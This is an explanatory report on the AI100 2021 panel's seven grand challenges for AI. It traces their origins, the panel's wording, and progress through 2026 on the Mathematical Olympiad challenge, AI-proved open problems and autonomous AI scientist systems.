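# The AI100 2021 list of grand challenges for AI, how far off they looked, and which have been met

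## What the 2021 panel was asked and what it listed

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a recurring review of AI and its effects on society, based at Stanford University. Every five years, a standing committee of AI experts recruits a new panel to write a report on the state of the field. Reports have come out in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The 2021 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, named seven "grand challenges" for AI, meaning hard, publicly stated goals that give research a direction. Some had a definite endpoint, such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others were broad research questions, such as how to build machines that can follow human norms. The list is a record of what a group of leading researchers thought was still hard in 2021.

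### AI100 and its standing questions

The study goes back to 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He brought together AI experts and scholars of law, philosophy and cognitive science to discuss where AI might lead. According to AI100, their questions were too large for a single study. Horvitz then proposed a century-long program, which Stanford accepted in 2014.

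The first report dealt mainly with typical North American cities. For the second, the standing committee wanted something that later panels could build on, so it wrote 12 "standing questions" for each new panel to answer. Horvitz reasoned that it takes at least two points to define a line. The committee added two more questions from workshops, one on using AI to predict what people will do and one on using AI in the care of others.

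The 12 questions range from the best pictures of AI's progress to its most pressing dangers. The third is "What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?" The committee asked for problems that inspire researchers but did not ask how soon anyone would solve them, which partly explains why the answer contains so little about timing.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the 2021 panel. Its 17 members started work in the fall of 2020 and could not meet in person because of the pandemic. They included computer scientists and specialists in law, political science, sociology and economics. A few members worked at companies, including Google and LinkedIn.

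The two panel members who matter most for the list of challenges are Gillian Hadfield and Hiroaki Kitano. Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at the University of Toronto who then directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute, led the work on the third answer, according to the institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* (2021). She described the answer as a move away from performance benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score) and toward "fundamental goals around AI's cooperation with humans and normativity". Normativity, one of her research subjects, here means the system of rules and expectations a community uses to judge whether conduct is acceptable. Kitano, of Sony AI and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, helped found two of the projects on the list.

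So at least three of the seven entries were close to the work of someone on the panel. AI100 acknowledges this in general terms by presenting the report as an "insider's" view of the field. The list, too, is best read as a choice by people with their own commitments, and other experts might well have picked differently.

The panel wrote for four audiences: the general public, industry, governments, and AI researchers with their institutions and funders. It hoped to help the researchers and funders set priorities, and a list of grand challenges is mostly useful to them.

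### Raj Reddy's list of 1988

The panel opened its third answer, AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, by saying that grand challenges have played a significant role in AI research since at least 1988. That year Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University, who later won the Turing Award, gave his presidential address to the AAAI. In *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Reddy (1988) reviewed some thirty years of work in the field and then set out the challenges he saw as motivating it.

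Reddy (2019) defined the term much later in *Grand Challenges of AI*, the slides for a lecture in Heidelberg. He described a grand challenge as a difficult, goal-directed research effort "with distinct metrics". He also gave practical reasons for setting one. A funder who awards a grant has to judge in advance who will succeed, while a prize goes to whoever does. Because nobody needs to know beforehand which approach will work, people can try ideas that would otherwise look too risky. An open contest also attracts many more people.

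The 2021 panel went back over six of Reddy's challenges. It counted four as "fully or significantly solved":

- a system that can read a textbook and answer questions
- a chess machine of world-champion strength
- a car that avoids accidents
- a telephone that translates

It left two challenges open: mathematical discovery and a self-replicating system in which a small set of machine tools produces other tools from raw materials found nearby.

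The evidence for the four successes is uneven. It is clearest for chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. For the telephone, the panel cited a news story about Google's Assistant translating on a phone. For the car, it cited a robotics paper on how an autonomous vehicle can choose among several driving policies, which is better evidence of good research than of a car that reliably avoids accidents.

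The textbook reader is the weakest of the four, and the panel partly retracted its verdict in a footnote: "Arguably, the challenge is partially solved." Its evidence was GPT-3, a language model (a system trained to predict text) that OpenAI had released in 2020. After training on a large collection of textbooks and other online material, GPT-3 could answer many questions reasonably well, and some not at all. Even its correct answers only loosely fit Reddy's challenge as the panel stated it, because reading a textbook and answering questions about it is different from answering questions after training on data that included thousands of books.

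Others who reviewed the list at about the same time reached similar conclusions. In *Grand Challenges in AI*, the abstract for his 2019 lecture, Reddy counted both chess and the car as settled. Three decades after the address, Ganesh Mani wrote in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* that the chess challenge had been met "in short order", but that self-replicating systems still needed more focus and more breakthroughs.

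The car has advanced since then, and companies such as Waymo now run driverless taxis in several American cities. These cars still crash, so "significantly solved" remains a better description than "fully solved". The machine tools look about as far off as they did in 2021. Hobbyists have built 3D printers that print many of their own plastic parts, but the motors, the electronics and usually the plastic come from a supplier, and Reddy required the tools to use what is locally available. Mathematical discovery has changed the most of the six challenges since the panel called it open.

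### Two kinds of challenge

Reddy's challenges were concrete tasks, and the panel still included goals of that kind, with "a clear marker of success". Its example was the board game Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a world champion shortly before the first AI100 report came out. But the panel also argued that research too closely tuned to benchmarks can lead away from AI that serves people well, so it widened the term "grand challenge" to include open research questions that nobody can score.

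This changes what "grand challenge" means. Three of the panel's seven entries would not qualify under Reddy's definition, with its distinct metrics.

Four of the seven challenges have a contest or a stated goal. The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. RoboCup is an international robotics competition, best known for robot football. The International Mathematical Olympiad challenge is for an AI system to win a gold medal in that yearly contest for high-school students. The AI Scientist challenge calls for a system that does research on its own and makes major discoveries.

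The other three challenges have no set endpoint. AIhub's *One hundred year study on artificial intelligence AI100 2021 report released* (2021) refers to them only as "broader challenges". Generalizability is a system's ability to apply what it learned on one task to a new one. Causality involves understanding cause and effect, including what would happen if someone intervened or what might have happened under different conditions. Normativity involves recognizing a community's norms, adapting as they change, and using them to justify decisions.

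Even the first four goals vary widely in how precisely they are defined. The Olympiad challenge has exact rules, and RoboCup depends on the result of a match. The AI Scientist challenge requires someone to judge which discoveries are "worthy of the Nobel Prize". The Turing test is the least precise, because the panel described several versions of it. In the usual one, people mistake the machine for a human. The panel suggested that a better goal today might be a machine that talks fluently *without* anyone mistaking it for a human, partly because of the harm from tricking people. A system cannot do both in the same conversation, so whether it passes the Turing test depends on which version the judge uses.

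The table gives all seven, with the panel's own phrases in quotation marks.

| Challenge | Stated criterion | The panel's words on the distance left | Target date, and who set it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing test | In fluent text conversation, people mistake the machine for a human (the usual version) | Models such as GPT-3 are "still unreliable and often err", especially "in long passages or an interactive setting" | None |
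| RoboCup | A team of fully autonomous robots beats the football World Cup champions | "the level of play remains far from real-world soccer" | 2050, set by RoboCup |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | In the time a contestant gets, an AI system writes solutions that a theorem prover can check in 10 minutes, and scores enough for a gold medal | Nothing | None |
| AI Scientist | An AI system does autonomous research and makes major discoveries, some "worthy of the Nobel Prize" or similar recognition | Nothing | 2050, set by Hiroaki Kitano |
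| Generalizability | None. The aim is to transfer learning from a training task to a novel one | Current techniques are "making headway on this problem", but frequency shifts in the data still interfere | None |
| Causality | None. The aim is to understand causal relationships and predict the effects of new interventions | "only limited capacity to discover causal knowledge of the world" | None |
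| Normativity | None. The aim is to understand and adapt to changing human norms, and to answer to the institutions that apply them | "a massive challenge"; even within one shared framework, "the challenges are daunting" | None |

### No forecast from the panel

The panel gave no probabilities or dates of its own for any of the seven challenges. Both 2050 dates came from the projects themselves, and the panel repeated them without saying whether it believed them. They should not be read as the panel's view, even though Kitano was a member.

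For the Olympiad challenge, the panel gave the rules for success but didn't say how well any existing system did at such problems or whether a gold medal looked close. For the AI Scientist challenge, it gave a date and mentioned a February 2020 workshop that proposed a global initiative, but it didn't assess what AI could do in science at the time. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the panel was too cautious or too bold about these two challenges.

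For the other five, the panel described what systems of the day could and couldn't do, and those descriptions can be compared with later systems. It also made a few claims about what progress would take. These have no dates but could still turn out wrong, and they are probably the closest the answer comes to prediction. The panel wrote that a robust ability to generalize "will likely require the integration of symbolic and probabilistic reasoning", meaning a combination of methods based on logic and methods based on statistics. It thought machines would likely have to learn from small samples and by analogy, as people do, and that building systems significantly more powerful than those of 2021 would require teaching them about cause and effect.

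### The 2026 panel

The next panel published its report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, chaired the panel. Its 12 members, fewer than on the last panel, included Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Walsh had also served in 2021.

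This panel took up the same 12 standing questions, including the one on grand challenges, and condensed its report into 12 takeaways, which *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reprinted. None of the takeaways names the Turing test, RoboCup or the Olympiad, but several bear on the old list. The panel listed mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming and that people had believed to be beyond its reach. It wrote that AI is also transforming science. The fuller German wording in Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026) adds that research that used to take years now takes months or weeks.

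In the same takeaway, the panel wrote that AI "raises many new scientific grand challenges that demand attention". "Grand challenges" here means problems that AI's success has created for science, whereas in 2021 it mostly meant things that AI could not yet do.

The 2026 panel attributed the main advances in generative AI to scaling, which means building systems with ever more computing power and data, and said this approach is now running into limits on both. The success of scaling is some evidence against the 2021 panel's expectation that better generalization would need a blend of logic and statistics, but it doesn't refute it, since a system can improve enormously on many tasks and still generalize poorly.

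The last takeaway is about forecasting. The panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and wrote that "few people predicted where AI would be today", even in 2021. It expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace held, and warned readers that its own report would be out of date by the time they read it.

Wooldridge gave a talk on the report at Stanford on November 18. Stanford HAI, the institute that administers AI100, announced in *AI100* (2026) that he would close by returning to "the 2021 panel's predictions" and asking why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. The panel made no dated predictions about the grand challenges. If it underestimated scaling in this part of its report, it would have done so in its view of what GPT-3 and its successors would lack.

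## The Mathematical Olympiad and mathematical discovery

The 2021 panel linked the Olympiad challenge to mathematical discovery, a goal on Reddy's list that it counted as still unmet. The two goals are very different, because an Olympiad problem has a known solution that a very good student can find in an afternoon, while discovery means finding something nobody knew.

### The contest and the IMO Grand Challenge

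Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) get six problems over two days, three a day, with 4.5 hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and a correct answer earns little without a proof. About half of the contestants win medals, and the IMO sets the cutoffs so that the ratio of gold to silver to bronze is roughly 1:2:3. The gold cutoff therefore varies from year to year. It was 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

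In September 2019 Leonardo de Moura, the computer scientist who created the proof-checking program Lean, announced a challenge to build an AI that could win gold. He did so in the thread *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019) on Lean Zulip, the forum where Lean's users talk. Asked about a reward, he offered glory, "AI legend status" and a seven-digit salary. The organizers of the IMO Grand Challenge proposed these rules on its website:

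- The AI receives each problem as a formal statement in Lean and must return a formal proof.
- Lean must be able to check each proof in 10 minutes, and there is no partial credit.
- The AI gets the same 4.5 hours per three problems as a student, with no limit on computing power.
- It cannot query the internet.
- Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest, in a form that others can easily reproduce.
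- It must score enough points for a gold medal that year.

The 2021 panel's summary of the rules left out the open release, the internet ban and the lack of partial credit. The lack of partial credit makes the challenge harder than it looks, because if every problem scores either 0 or 7, an AI needs 35 points to reach a cutoff of 29.

The panel also wrote that a committee "has set precise parameters for success", but the organizers had called their rules "only a preliminary proposal" and never finished them. In May 2021 Jason Rute, a regular on Lean Zulip, had already concluded that the challenge was essentially whether a computer can get a gold medal. In November 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told a newcomer there that it was "basically an inactive idea from many years ago". The challenge can therefore be read strictly, with all the proposed rules, or loosely, as Rute's question.

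### Formal proofs and prose proofs

Most proofs, at the Olympiad and in journals, are written in sentences and formulas meant to convince a trained reader, who fills in small gaps. Lean is a programming language in which authors write both the theorem and the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large community library of mathematics already proved in Lean.

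For example, this is the claim that two odd integers add up to an even one:

```
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a gap that the prover must fill with a proof the kernel accepts. Here one line is enough (`exact ha.add_odd hb`), because Mathlib already contains the fact. An Olympiad problem is set up the same way, but the proof may run to hundreds of lines.

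Lean is useful for AI because a language model can easily write a convincing argument that contains a mistake, and Lean's kernel will catch the mistake. However, someone has to translate the problem into Lean first. Many Olympiad problems ask the student to "determine" a number or a set, so the student must find the answer before proving it. A Lean theorem normally includes the answer, so a careless translation can give it away.

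In June 2025, Joseph Myers, who has written Lean versions of Olympiad problems, discussed on Lean Zulip how to mark AI entries fairly. He thought formal entries were easier to mark, apart from the issue with "determine" problems and provided the formal statements were correct. He wanted prose entries to be marked by the coordinators who had marked the students' work that year, rather than by the developers. He also wanted the AI to choose which attempt to submit, so that people could not pick the best of a hundred.

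### What forecasters expected

Two months after the panel's report, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were looking for concrete predictions on which they disagreed. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the grand challenge's time limits and other conditions. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

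Christiano had raised his estimate after looking at past problems and cutoffs. In some years four solved problems are enough for gold, and mechanical methods can solve many geometry problems and inequalities, so an AI with four tries might get lucky. He gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving a contest's hardest problem.

Other people's expectations varied. One commenter on the bet thought most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. A trader on Manifold, a prediction market, reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. The people closest to the challenge may have been the most skeptical. One mathematician wrote on Lean Zulip in May 2021 that they would be extremely impressed by a single point out of 42.

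### Results from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points on the Olympiad problems, one short of gold. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, which uses its own formal language for geometry, solved a fourth. Experts had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Buzzard wrote on Lean Zulip that "on the plus side this hammers SOTA," meaning that it was far ahead of the previous best.

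AlphaProof solved the problem that students found hardest, which only five of them solved, but failed on both combinatorics problems. This reversed the order Christiano had expected, although AlphaProof took many times the allowed time. A commenter on his post had offered to bet that solving the hardest problem would be easier for AI than winning gold.

Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard a year later, in July 2025. Each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, as Chen (2026) recalls in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both were language models that read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs in prose, within the 4.5-hour sittings. The contest's coordinators marked Google's entry, as Myers had recommended, but OpenAI hired former medalists to mark its own. OpenAI had declined to take part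 in a formal version of the contest because, according to a message on Lean Zulip, it wasn't planning to use Lean.

Two companies entered formal proofs in 2025. ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached a silver-medal score of 30 points in three days and solved a fifth problem after the deadline. Harmonic's Aristotle produced formally verified solutions to five problems, enough for gold even without partial credit.

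In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both reported perfect scores, according to AFP's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Huawei had an official invitation, and *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), from the Chinese portal 中华网, quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulating the company on "a perfect score of 42 points". Huawei's system was an agent built for the contest and could use outside tools for algebra and drawing figures, according to 钟's *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (2026).

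| Entry | Score (gold cutoff) | Time | Form of proof | Open release before the contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 (29) | Up to three days | Lean and a geometry language | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 (35) | Within the limit | Prose | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 (35) | Within the limit | Prose | No |
| Seed-Prover, 2025 | 30 (35) | Three days | Lean and a geometry language | No |
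| Aristotle, 2025 | Five problems solved (35) | Unclear | Formally verified | No |
| Huawei, 2026 | 42 | Two contest days | No claim of Lean proofs | None announced |
| Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 | Unclear | No claim of Lean proofs | Unclear |

### Has anyone met the conditions?

No announced entry has met every condition. The systems that wrote proofs in prose met the score and time conditions, but Lean could not check their proofs. Aristotle came closest among the formal systems, but it did not meet the open-release condition, so it would fall short whatever its running time. The Lean community saw this at once. "I don't think anyone is claiming that they have met the presumed conditions," Eric Wieser wrote on Lean Zulip in July 2025, and another user said that two of the four criteria, Lean and reproducibility, were missing.

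The open-release condition has since become easier to meet. In June 2026, *MaxProof* (2026) described a search method for MiniMax-M3, a released model. The model writes many candidate proofs, checks and repairs them, and runs a tournament to choose the one it submits. With this method, the model scored 35 on the 2025 problems, but it did so a year after the contest and without using Lean.

The last gap may remain partly because nobody has much to gain from closing it. During the 2025 contest, Rute pointed out on Lean Zulip that anyone could run the open formal provers on the new problems, but he doubted that anyone would, because it is expensive and complicated. AI systems have since written Lean proofs of far harder theorems, so anyone who wants to build a system that satisfies the whole list probably can.

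The challenge is partly met on the strict reading, but on the loose reading, which requires only that a computer can win gold, it was met in July 2025, less than four years after the panel's report.

The bet had the same ambiguity. Christiano explained in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the Manifold market, that his 8% was the probability that an AI built before the contest could get gold. The 2025 systems fit that description, so Yudkowsky was closer. But he had also thought gold unlikely, and Christiano scored a win as one bit of evidence, about the difference between 8% and 16%.

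### AI proofs of open problems

In a footnote, AI100's panel explained why it counted mathematical discovery as open. Proof checkers and some brute-force theorem provers existed, but no system was capable of "generating a novel interesting mathematical conjecture and proving it in a way humans understand". Almost all of the progress since then has been in proving conjectures, rather than in posing them or making the proofs understandable.

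AI's mathematical discoveries started with small problems. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their agent had settled 9 of 353 open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. In August, AI's greatest successes in mathematics were still answers to Erdős's problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

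The next result concerned a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On September 8, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which gives a proof, in prose and in Lean, that it can. The work took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

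Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result massive but "not without controversy". Part of the dispute is about which question OpenAI answered. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a contested loophole. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

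On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the company's figures. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the success rate was around 9%. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which the paper considered normal for new mathematics.

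On November 20, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the most famous of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, from 1859, puts a tight bound on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

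Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their checks show what it takes to trust a proof that nobody has read. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors in other programming languages, then checked the proof itself. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

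Three days later, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that computer scientists have treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*). The proof shows that no formula-like procedure of reasonable size, using only additions and multiplications, can compute the permanent of a large matrix, although the very similar determinant is easy to compute. OpenAI released its own proof soon afterward.

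*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, some by AI alone and some by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than general proofs, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

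### How far people can follow the proofs

Some of these proofs are quite readable. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 and that other researchers were building on it by August. In two of the October proofs, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a construction he calls one of his few tricks. The proofs solve problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the work "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). If an expert can recognize his own technique in a proof and see what is new about its use, the proof is understandable in the panel's sense.

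Navier–Stokes is a worse case. The solution came with a write-up, but two weeks later mathematicians said they weren't learning much from it, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*.

The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Alpöge's attempt at a prose version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the proof's ideas (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Torres also reports that a human author's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. People could read this one, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

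The mathematician Johan Commelin foresaw the difficulty when the Olympiad challenge launched. In Lean Zulip's *F2F* (2019), he asked whether human judges would be unable to say why they should trust a Lean proof or why it deserved a gold medal. Explaining why a proof can be trusted has turned out to be easier than explaining why it deserves a medal.

Whether human understanding matters depends on what the proofs are for. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argued that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI both understand and apply the ideas. The 2021 panel didn't consider that alternative, and its definition requires that humans understand.

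### Who poses the conjecture

People posed all of the famous problems that AI settled in 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis, Erdős left hundreds of questions, and OpenAI gave its model a list of problems. Knowing which statements to work on is a large part of the work, and people had already done that part for the AI systems.

Computers have long been able to produce conjectures. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that made conjectures about graphs, which mathematicians went on to prove or refute. Producing interesting conjectures is the hard part, and interest is difficult to score because mathematicians often take years to decide what interests them. A long proof also needs many intermediate statements, and the Riemann library must contain thousands that nobody had written down before. Some may matter in their own right, but people would first have to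 find them among 17 million lines.

The panel's challenge of mathematical discovery has been partly met. AI now proves open conjectures faster than mathematicians do, and people can follow some of those proofs. There is no well-known case yet of an AI system posing a conjecture that mathematicians found important and then proving it in a form they could understand.

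## The two goals set for 2050: an AI scientist and robot football champions

Hiroaki Kitano, the panel member who proposed the AI Scientist challenge, wants an AI system that can run a whole research program, including in fields where ideas can only be tested in a laboratory. Proving theorems is a small part of that goal. Kitano also helped found RoboCup, and the target date for both projects is 2050.

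### What Kitano asked for

Kitano (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, proposed building a system that makes Nobel-worthy discoveries in biomedicine. He chose biomedicine because he thought it had become too complex for the human mind. Researchers publish more than a million papers a year, and many of these papers leave out details or contradict each other. He wanted the system to use brute force, generating and testing nearly every possible hypothesis. He argued that scientists care so much about asking the right question because their time and money are limited, and that such a system would depend less on intuition.

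That paper gave a 2050 date for RoboCup but none for the AI scientist. In February 2020 the Alan Turing Institute organized the workshop that proposed a global initiative. By October 2020 the initiative had a 2050 target, which appears in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020). Kitano's *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) then stated the full goal of creating AI scientists that do research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050".

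An AI can't literally win a Nobel Prize, because only living people, organizations and institutions are eligible, according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*. But Kitano called the prize a symbol. He cared more about a machine that keeps making discoveries, and wrote that one discovery would not be enough. He would consider the challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was a person or a machine. The 2021 panel asked only for discoveries "worthy of the Nobel Prize or other relevant recognition", which an AI could make without winning a prize.

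Kitano described several stages on the way to an AI scientist, with people doing less at each one. At first AI is a tool for single tasks. Next come "robot scientists" such as Adam, which worked out the functions of yeast genes, and Eve, which found that a cancer drug candidate might work against malaria. He called both highly automated but not autonomous, since people had designed the problem and the process in detail. At the semi-autonomous stage, people say what to investigate and the machine works out how. Finally, the machine picks its own questions. Even then, he doubted that it could be completely autonomous, because its owner's intentions would still influence it.

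### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 did alone

Most of the best-known systems are at the semi-autonomous stage, or close to it.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, automates machine learning research, where an experiment is a computer program that an AI system can run itself. Its AI Scientist-v2 wrote the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The system wrote the code, ran it and drafted the text. Sakana's staff chose three papers to submit, and the workshop accepted one.

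A scientist types a research goal into Google's AI co-scientist, and its agents propose hypotheses, debate them and refine the best. Scientists have tested its ideas in three areas of biomedicine, including new uses for existing drugs against a form of leukemia. In another area, it proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had already found the same explanation but had not yet published it. The result was impressive, but Kitano wanted new discoveries and explicitly excluded rediscoveries.

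FutureHouse, a research lab in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that proposed an existing eye drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested the experiments and analyzed the results, while people did the laboratory work. Kosmos, a system from a company that grew out of FutureHouse, works for up to 12 hours on a dataset and a question that people give it. Stanford HAI reports that in an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Scientists who worked with it said one run did about six months' worth of research.

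General-purpose models now do some of this work too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed small proteins to stick to each of 15 target proteins, and had succeeded for 14 (eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026)). Anthropic set the task, and two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

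A month later Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology. The word is controversial. MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports an objection to treating AI as the discoverer, on the grounds that new knowledge comes from collaboration and an ever-growing set of tools. That is a fair description of most science, but the same argument would make it hard to credit any single human scientist. Kitano asks more narrowly which parts of the work the machine did without being told how.

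### Judging the parts of the criterion

The panel's definition of an AI scientist lists several abilities, and AI has made very uneven progress on them.

| Part of the criterion | Verdict | What AI does now | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing research goals | Open | Proposes questions within a topic | Choose the topic, and usually the question |
| Designing experiments | Partly met | Designs molecules, drug tests and computer experiments | Set the constraints |
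| Collecting data | Partly met | Runs its own code and some laboratory robots | Most laboratory work |
| Noticing a significant discovery | Partly met | Finds patterns that people missed | Decide which ones matter |
| Writing it up and explaining its importance | Partly met | Writes papers, at least one good enough for a workshop | Choose what to submit and judge its importance |
| Nobel-level discoveries | Partly met | Solves famous open problems in mathematics | Pose the problems |

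AI scientists are weakest at choosing research goals. A scientist involved in the Nobel Turing Challenge told AIhub that AI often has better ideas than people in a narrow area but lacks "the big picture", and that it is "not close" to directing research. ARIA, a British research agency, seems to agree. It offers teams up to £500,000 to build an AI scientist, but the applicants name the problem it will work on. In *AI Scientist*, ARIA also tells applicants to state clearly what any human did, a practice more announcements in this field should follow.

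Kitano saw that it is hard to choose which questions to pursue, because a major discovery often depends on earlier findings that looked unimportant. A machine that always pursues the most promising question may therefore stop too soon. This was another reason he wanted a very broad search.

A broad search is difficult because somebody has to do the experiments. Kitano cited an analysis of 1,628 papers which found that commercial robots could already automate 86–89% of the experimental protocols. The remaining difficulty is joining the machines into one system, which few laboratories have done. An AI can also make mistakes with existing data. Anthropic lists some that are easy to make with virus databases, such as treating part of a genome as the whole.

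AI can notice new patterns in scientific data. James Zou's group at Stanford gave a system a published paper on COVID-19 and its data, and the system found that certain immune cells were more likely to swell as they died, which the paper hadn't covered. Recognizing which findings are important is harder. One AI model learned to predict how a planet orbits a star but couldn't reproduce the laws of physics behind the orbit, and a scientist would count those laws as the discovery.

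Doing all the parts in sequence is harder still. In a study of 57 AI agents, the agents completed individual scientific tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects, from the idea to the final report, only 1% of the time, according to Scientific American. Errors accumulating across steps could explain much of the gap. An agent that got each step right 70% of the time would finish about 1% of projects with 13 independent steps.

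The leading models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, a test of whether agents can reproduce entire astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, a set of research questions whose answers are spread over several papers, the best agent got 38.8% right and experts with PhDs got 83.5%. Both results come from a Stanford HAI chapter and are already dated, since they describe models from 2025. The same chapter described long-standing Erdős conjectures as "well beyond current capabilities", but AI was solving some of them by May 2026.

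### Why the AlphaFold prize does not count

In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins.

AlphaFold is clearly important enough for a Nobel Prize, but in Kitano's terms it is still a tool, though an extraordinarily good one, because it did only one part of the work. People had worked on the problem for about 50 years. They chose it, gathered the known structures that AlphaFold learned from, designed the network and explained why the result mattered. The Nobel committee rewarded AlphaFold's developers for building the system, not for anything it had discovered by itself.

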